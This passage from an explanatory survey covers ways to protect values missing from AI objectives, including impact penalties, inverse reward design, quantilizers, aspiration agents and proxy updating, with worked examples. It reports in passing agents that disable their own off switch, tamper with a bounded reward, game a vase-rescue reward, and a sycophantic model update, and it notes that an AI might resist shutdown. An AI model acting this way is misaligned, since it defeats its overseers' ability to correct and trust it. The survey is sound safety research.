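Twelve people then taught a real Franka robot arm by guiding it by hand. Before each set of demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed the movement it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The change in reward below compares what the robot had learned before and after the demonstrations, scaled by the range of rewards among the test movements.

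| Before the demonstrations, the robot | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred this |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| showed its current movement | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only approach that improved the reward on average. Its advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant, but the differences in workload and preference were not significant. Some people liked seeing a concrete movement they could fix, although those who saw one often misidentified what was wrong with it.

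Much of the improvement came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations in step 5. Without that weighting, naming the feature changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the other conditions. When every condition used the weighting, the remaining differences were not significant. But justifying the weighting requires knowing what people were attending to, and naming a feature gives good reason to think they were attending to it. When the robot named one feature, people became less consistent on the others, which suggests that they did shift their attention.

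The study does not test the central ambiguity. Every participant heard at the start that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to any of them. The robot also always named the correct feature, because the researchers had chosen that feature in advance.

A person who doesn't care whether the cup is near the laptop might still keep it away after being asked to focus on the laptop, just as people might tick objectives on a master list that they didn't have before seeing it. Merker and colleagues suggest asking whether the feature matters before requesting demonstrations. The wording also needs care, because when asked about the laptop, some participants kept the arm as far from it as possible, while others showed how close the arm could safely go.

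### Questions about what the robot may change

A robot can also ask what it may change before anyone has demonstrated or corrected anything. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of a robot's surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. The robot leaves the features it is unsure about unchanged until it has permission to change them.

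Asking about everything would exhaust the user, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plan. In one example, it has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes. A third box and another door are never worth touching, whatever the user says about the rest, so the robot doesn't ask about them.

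If the robot can ask only a few questions, it picks those with the smallest *maximum regret*, the most it could lose by not having asked different ones. Suppose a delivery takes 60 minutes by a permitted route, 30 minutes across a lawn or 40 minutes through a closed gate, and the robot can ask about the lawn or the gate.

- If it asks about the lawn, the worst case is that the lawn is forbidden but the gate would have been allowed. It loses 20 minutes.
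- If it asks about the gate, the worst case is that the gate is forbidden but the lawn would have been allowed. It loses 30 minutes.

The robot therefore asks about the lawn. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same researchers consider a robot that starts with no route it knows to be safe. It asks about as few side effects as it can before finding a safe route or proving that none exists.

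These questions can remind people of things they forgot to mention before the robot does any damage. But the robot needs a complete model of its surroundings and a list of everything in them that it might change. If the lawn contains a bed of seedlings that the model doesn't represent, the robot will never ask about them. The answers also depend on whom the robot asks, since a depot manager may permit a six o'clock start that the neighbours would have refused.

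### Unlisted dimensions in people's ratings

Developers of language models have far more reactions, because people compare huge numbers of answers and say which they prefer. One way to interpret these choices is to sort them by a fixed list. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses five dimensions, such as style and harmlessness, with five options in each. A language model reads each pair of answers and picks the option in each dimension that probably explains the person's choice, so the method can't record a reason outside those 25 options.

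Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for the reasons for people's choices without listing them first. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a neural network that learns a large set of recurring patterns and describes each piece of text with only a few of them. Software then selects the patterns that predict those choices and describes them in plain language, for example "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers", a step that *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* explains for a similar method. In that paper, five to ten such descriptions accounted for much of the preference signal in six datasets.

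Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets and found that people's preferences depended heavily on where the data came from. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while the people who rated answers for the research datasets HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples in the LMArena data improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance.

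This method can reveal an axis that nobody had named, which the robot's feature lists can't do. A developer who thought the votes measured helpfulness could discover that voters also penalise refusals. The method shows only what influences people's choices, so someone still has to decide whether it should. Here, the developer would want to reverse the preference rather than satisfy it.

The data also limit what the method can find. *What's In My Human Feedback?* distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. If both answers in every pair flatter the user equally, the votes can't show what people think of flattery.

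### Effects that nobody reacts to

These methods get no data from a resident who wakes at six and says nothing, because the resident doesn't push the robot, demonstrate a route, answer its questions or rate its work. But people also shape their surroundings before a robot arrives, and the results can reveal what they care about.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give the example of Alice, who asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room for some time, so she has probably been avoiding it. For each possible set of preferences θ, the robot calculates how likely the present state s₀ would be:

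P(s₀ | θ) = the sum of P(history | θ) over every history that ends in s₀.

It picks the preferences that make the present state most likely and adds them to the reward for reaching the door.

Suppose a person who didn't care about the vase would break it on one crossing in five. The chance of the vase surviving 20 crossings would then be 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Someone who cared and always avoided it would leave it intact, so an intact vase is about 87 times as likely if the person cares. The robot would learn nothing from a vase in a corner where nobody walked, because it would be intact either way.

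Shah and colleagues compared this method with an impact penalty that discourages a robot from making other states of the world harder to reach. They used small simulated worlds:

| Situation | Impact penalty | Inference from the initial state |
|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the robot's direct path | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase |
| Alice has started to fill a basket with apples | Leaves the apples | Harvests the apples |
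| A toy train will stop without a new battery, and nobody has asked the robot to keep it running | Lets the train stop | Supplies the battery |
| A vase stands far from Alice's usual route | Avoids the vase | Breaks the vase |

The inference lets the robot make changes that Alice would welcome, which the penalty discourages. But it fails for the faraway vase, because Alice never had a reason to go near it. The robot did avoid that vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, since she might have had to walk around it.

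The robot can also infer a mistaken preference from accurate evidence. When a battery had disappeared and the train was running, it inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because either preference would explain what it saw.

As in the work on demonstrations, the researchers gave the robot its features, including the number of broken vases. The robot inferred only the weights of these features and didn't discover that vases can break. It was also given an exact model of how its world worked, which Shah and colleagues call an unrealistic assumption. The method misses anything that people value but did not bring about. For example, the robot would not infer that people need oxygen in the air, because the oxygen is there in spite of what people do.

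An untrampled flower bed beside a busy path would be good evidence for the courier robot that people want to protect the bed, even if the robot never meets the gardener. A quiet street at six in the morning is weaker evidence that residents want quiet. They may have kept the street quiet because they value their sleep, or there may never have been anything to deliver at that hour.

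## Protecting what is not on the list

Even if the courier's designers have no evidence about what residents value, they could tell the robot to leave the street much as it found it, to stop short of the highest score, or to accept a new score when something goes wrong. Researchers have developed all three ideas into methods for protecting omitted axes. Each method relies on an assumption about the axis it should protect, and fails when that assumption is false.

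### Penalties for lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write a robot's score at each step under an impact penalty as

r − β · d(s, s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the present state of the world and s′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with. The function d measures the difference between the two, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible changes would stop a robot from making an omelette, because that means breaking eggs. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the vase.

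One simple choice for d is *unreachability*, which asks only whether the robot can get back to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which looks at every state the robot might want to reach:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) × the sum over all states x of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

N is the number of possible states. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't, so d is the share of states that the robot could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

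Suppose the courier robot works in a walled yard, three squares by four, that contains one crate. The robot can push the crate but not pull it. The robot and the crate are always on different squares, so there are 12 × 11 = 132 states. The robot can reach all 132 as long as the crate is on one of the two middle squares. A crate against a wall can only slide along that wall, and a crate in a corner is stuck.

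| The robot pushes the crate | States it can still reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the other middle square | 132 | 0 | 0 |
| against a long wall | 44 | 1 | 0.67 |
| into a corner | 11 | 1 | 0.92 |

If pushing the crate against the wall saves time worth 2 points, and the penalty applies once, any β above 3 makes the robot take the slower route.

Krakovna and colleagues tested a similar grid in which the shortest path pushes a box into a corner. With relative reachability, the robot took the longer, safer path. With unreachability it did not, because even the safe push prevented an exact return to the starting arrangement. But the researchers chose β for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one that did best on a hidden score, which included the side effect. Designers who don't know what they have left out can't tune β this way.

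Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. Their robot has a set of *auxiliary* goals that it doesn't pursue, and it pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = the sum over all auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could still collect on goal i after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The robot maximises R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale, where R is the task reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty and the scale is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and acting instead of doing nothing changes the first value from 6 to 3 and the second from 4 to 5. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4, because it counts the gain on the second goal as well as the loss on the first. The scale is 6 + 4 = 10, so acting subtracts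 0.4λ from the task reward.

The auxiliary goals can be random, and five were enough in the experiments. Breaking an expensive machine interferes with almost anything a factory robot might later have to do, so a robot that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

Turner and colleagues ran tests in five small gridworlds. The robot had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, undoing a rescue it had just been rewarded for, and interfering with a process already under way. A robot without a penalty failed the first three tests. The full method passed all five, while each variant that changed one design choice failed at least one. The full method had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off switch.

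The penalty's strength, λ, also has a sharp limit. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the robot can earn no more reward on any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, so a goal worth 1 gives a net reward of only 1 − λ. The robot never finished the task when λ was above 1.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to SafeLife, a set of large random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live and die by simple rules. Using a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses scores from chosen evaluators instead of auxiliary goals and strengthens the penalty after each observed violation. This substantially reduced ethical violations in the game benchmark MACHIAVELLI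 while preserving reward, but the penalty adjusts only if somebody notices the violations. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) finds that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating models rather than when training them.

### What the robot's actions are compared with

The choice of baseline can create new problems. The obvious baseline is the robot's starting state, which Krakovna and colleagues tried in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. Robots with either relative reachability or the auxiliary-goal penalty took the dish off the belt, although this didn't help them reach their own goal.

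Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had never acted. This baseline gives the robot no reason to keep the sushi from the customer, who would have eaten it anyway. But in a second test, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. Under several versions of the penalty, the robot collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have been destroyed if the robot had never acted.

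*Stepwise inaction* avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for the same reasons. The method requires the robot to simulate what happens next, since a vase placed on a belt may not break until several steps later. It also requires that doing nothing be reasonably safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty by comparison.

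Designers also have to decide whether to penalize the robot for gaining options. If they penalize only losses, the robot can disable its off switch without penalty, because a running robot has more options than one that is switched off. Penalizing gains as well removes this loophole, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that it can also discourage changes people want. Impact penalties had the same drawback in the earlier example of Alice's apples.

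### The penalty is another chosen axis

An impact penalty adds an axis to the outcome space, and its designers decide what that axis measures. Relative reachability weights all states equally. Suppose a robot can move freely in a room with ten vases. Each vase it breaks halves the number of states it can still reach, so the penalty is 0.5 for the first vase, 0.25 for the second and about 0.001 for the tenth. A robot that has already broken several vases therefore has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but that again requires finding out what people value.

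The penalty also misses harm that doesn't reduce the robot's options. If the courier wakes a resident at six, the resident can sleep the next night, and the robot can still reach every state it could before. The same is true if it passes a pedestrian at 30 centimetres. Relative reachability would protect the flower bed but not either of the two axes omitted from the courier's table. The designers could add each resident's lost sleep to the state description, but they would have to identify that missing axis themselves first.

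*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the auxiliary-goal penalty protects the agent's own options rather than anyone else's. A parcel left across a wheelchair ramp barely affects a robot that can pick it up again, but it may keep a resident indoors all afternoon. The paper also describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that learns a penalty from feedback. The method puts the task first and accepts only a limited loss in task performance to reduce side effects. The learned penalty can cover harm to other people, provided someone reports it.

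Anything that affects neither the task score nor the penalty is still an omitted axis. If it competes with the measured axes for resources, the theorem about omitted attributes applies to it.

### Caution about unfamiliar features

A robot can also treat its own reward as unreliable in places its designers didn't have in mind. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called *inverse reward design*, in 2017. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a goal. Later the robot works somewhere that also has lava, which the designer never considered. The reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through the lava.

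With inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. It infers which true rewards would have made the written one a sensible choice in the original setting. That setting had no lava, so a true reward that heavily penalizes lava fits the evidence as well as one that strongly favors it.

Suppose each square of dirt scores −1. The short route has three squares of dirt and three of lava, and the long route has ten squares of dirt. If lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10 per square, the short route scores −33, −3 or +27, while the long route always scores −10. If all three values are equally likely, the short route averages −3, which is still better than −10. To avoid the lava, the robot has to be cautious as well as uncertain, for example by choosing the route with the best worst case.

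Krakovna and colleagues point out that inverse reward design assumes the written reward is correct for the original setting. If the designer tested the courier on a street where it woke people at six, and the reward didn't penalize noise, the robot would infer that noise there was acceptable. The method therefore helps with features that are new to the robot, but not with those that were present from the beginning and that nobody scored. Its caution about new features can also keep a robot away from harmless ones, such as a new cycle lane.

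### Choosing less than the best

Another approach is to optimise less. Cross and colleagues argue for this with an example of two trains approaching a junction. An agent controls two switches with four possible combined settings. People rate the best setting 0.9 and the one that makes the trains collide 0. The agent's score matches theirs on three settings but gives the collision 1, so a maximiser always causes the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people rate no outcome as perfect, a single wrong score can be enough to produce the worst outcome.

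One recommended design is Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. It starts from a *base distribution*, which is the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities.

A quantilizer limits every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has named. Restricting its choice to a fraction q of the base distribution multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If human couriers damage something once in 1,000 trips, a quantilizer that uses the top tenth of their behaviour does so at most once in 100 trips. Average harm rises by a factor of at most 10 for the same reason.

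In the railway example, the risk of a collision depends on the base distribution. If all four settings are equally likely, the top half contains the best setting and the one that causes the collision, so a quantilizer with q = 0.5 crashes the trains half the time. If the base is the behaviour of signallers who cause such a collision once in a million decisions, the same quantilizer causes at most two per million.

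But harm that is already common stays common, so if human couriers usually pass pedestrians at 40 centimetres, the robot probably will too. The limit also weakens if the robot quantilizes each step separately. With five steps and q = 0.1, a harmful sequence could become 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but SatisfIA points out that the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of states, so searching them soon becomes impractical.

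### Keeping expected outcomes inside an aspiration set

Aspiration-based agents also avoid maximising, but they have a target region instead of a ranking. The algorithm by Dima and colleagues carries this region forward from step to step:

1. Before acting, the agent uses its model of the world to estimate which average totals it can still reach from each state and after each action. With two axes, it finds three reference policies whose outcomes form a triangle that overlaps the aspiration set. Mixing the three policies can produce any average in the triangle.
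2. At each step, the agent picks one candidate action freely and others that can correct for it in different directions.
3. It gives each candidate its own smaller target, by shifting and shrinking the current one until it fits what that action makes possible.
4. It chooses among the candidates at random, with probabilities that keep the average inside the current target. The freely chosen action gets as much probability as this allows.
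5. When it sees the result, it sets a target for the new state in the same way.

If the model is correct, the expected totals end up inside the original set. This guarantee does not cover individual runs. In an example from SatisfIA, an agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days and should buy one in total on average. The simple version of the algorithm tosses a coin each day, so it ends with one apple half the time, none a quarter of the time and two a quarter of the time.

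An acceptable average can hide much worse results. SatisfIA describes an agent that is meant to restore the average global temperature and does so by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The actual algorithm prefers intermediate actions, but an aspiration that only constrains averages would not rule out this plan.

Many actions usually remain acceptable, so the agent needs a way to choose among them. It can choose at random, on the grounds that a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. It can also favour actions that resemble a default policy, such as what people usually do, or avoid situations from which it could make the world very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimising any of these safety criteria. They would make safer-looking actions more likely while keeping some randomness.

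In the recommender example, a request for 5 on revenue and 5 on engagement can produce any total from 10 to 20, depending on the levels of diversity and well-being the software picks. If it picks at random, with equal probability, from all the combinations the remaining budget allows, the average total is 16. The total has a 78% chance of beating 14.14, the best result on the measured front, but only a 21% chance of reaching the starting total of 18. Random choice usually does better here than maximising, but it also usually leaves people worse off than before.

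Favouring small changes would do better in this case. The recommender started at 5 on both diversity and well-being, and the acceptable state closest to that start is also the best one. But software that can't measure well-being can't calculate the full distance from the start. It can instead compare its actions with those of a default policy, though similar actions may affect users differently.

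SatisfIA's tests show how a plausible criterion can go wrong. An agent had a week to collect 14 apples and could take at most six a day. One criterion meant to prevent extreme actions made it take the maximum on the first two days. Another made it wait four days and then rush. SatisfIA acknowledges that a combined safety criterion may leave something out, which would make it another misspecified objective.

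A limited goal can also leave an agent free to cheat. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents on a bounded reward and gave them an action that tampered with it. Only 1 of 20 training runs learned to solve the task when tampering carried no penalty, compared with all 20 when each use carried a penalty of 0.1.

### Freezing attributes and updating the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the case where the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current level. The designers score the measured attributes at their true value, given those levels. Since the omitted attributes don't change, any gain in the score is an equal gain in utility.

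If the recommender starts at (4, 4, 5, 5) and freezes diversity and well-being, revenue and engagement can rise to 5 each, for the maximum total of 20. It can reach the maximum because the frozen attributes happened to start at their best levels. From (3, 3, 2, 2), revenue and engagement rise to 6.78 each and the total goes from 10 to 17.56. Freezing guarantees that optimising won't make things worse, but it also preserves any initial neglect.

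Alternatively, people can let the attributes change and keep updating the score. Without further assumptions this guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone can react. In the worst case, the best decision is to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when that helps a measured one.

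People then score the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that currently add the most utility per unit of budget. Any small trade the robot makes takes budget from an attribute that adds less. As long as the robot moves slowly compared with how often people update the score, utility keeps rising until the leading attributes have equal sensitivity.

In the recommender, the lowest attributes are always the most sensitive. Suppose the designers can score only two at a time and start with too much revenue:

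| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Score diversity and well-being | 8 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 18.39 |
| Score revenue and diversity, freeze the rest | 6.16 | 3.46 | 6.16 | 3.46 | 19.26 |
| Keep rescoring and freezing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

In the second row, the robot has taken budget from engagement until three attributes are equally sensitive. The designers can no longer pick out the two most sensitive, so the guarantee no longer applies, although revenue is still far too high. They next combine both methods by scoring the most and the least sensitive attributes and freezing the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this step leads to the best possible state, if returns diminish suitably.

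Neth replies that these guarantees require people to measure what they couldn't measure in the first place. The designers have to know the level of every attribute, since the score may need to include any of them. To calculate sensitivities, they also have to know how each attribute affects true utility. If they knew all that, they would hardly need a proxy. The proofs also rely on the compactness condition, which Neth rejects.

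This objection is serious for updating by sensitivity but less damaging to freezing. People can sometimes keep a thing unchanged by denying the robot access to it, even if they don't measure it. For example, a courier robot that can't enter a garden can't trample the flowers, even if nobody has counted them. Quiet and community well-being are harder to protect this way, because they depend on everything the robot or the recommender does.

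### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own proposal, *chill optimization*, requires less information. People start with the best proxy they can find and watch whether things are getting better or worse overall. If things get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and try again. They don't need to measure individual attributes or have an exact measure of utility. But they have no guarantee of reaching the best state, or even of improving on the start, because things may begin to get worse at once.

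The earlier recommender cuts diversity and well-being only when it needs the budget. A manager who notices the decline only after the total has fallen one point from its peak of 20 would stop with revenue and engagement at about 6.3 each and a total of 19, which is still better than the start. Near the front, the total falls much faster, which leaves less time to react.

OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update followed roughly this pattern. Some declines are harder to notice. Neth warns that harm may appear late, that people may blame the robot for a change that something else caused, and that institutions may have reasons to continue. An AI system might also resist being switched off.

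The table sets out what each method assumes about an omitted axis.

| Method | What it assumes about the omitted axis | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Damage to it makes some states harder to reach | Lost sleep and close passes leave every state reachable |
| Auxiliary goals | Damage to it changes how well the robot could pursue other goals | The robot ignores other people's options and may avoid welcome changes |
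| Inverse reward design | It involves something absent from the original setting | The robot repeats omissions that were already there |
| Quantilizer | Ordinary behaviour seldom harms it | Common harms continue, and rare ones can multiply over many steps |
| Aspiration set | Some acceptable plans preserve it, and the rule for choosing among them favours those plans | A harmful plan can meet the target equally well |
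| Freezing | The robot can leave it unchanged | Nobody can confirm that it stayed the same, or its starting level was already poor |
| Updating by sensitivity | People can measure it and know how much it matters now | People can't measure it, or the robot moves faster than they update |
| Stopping when things get worse | People notice its decline in time | The harm is delayed, hidden or blamed on something else |
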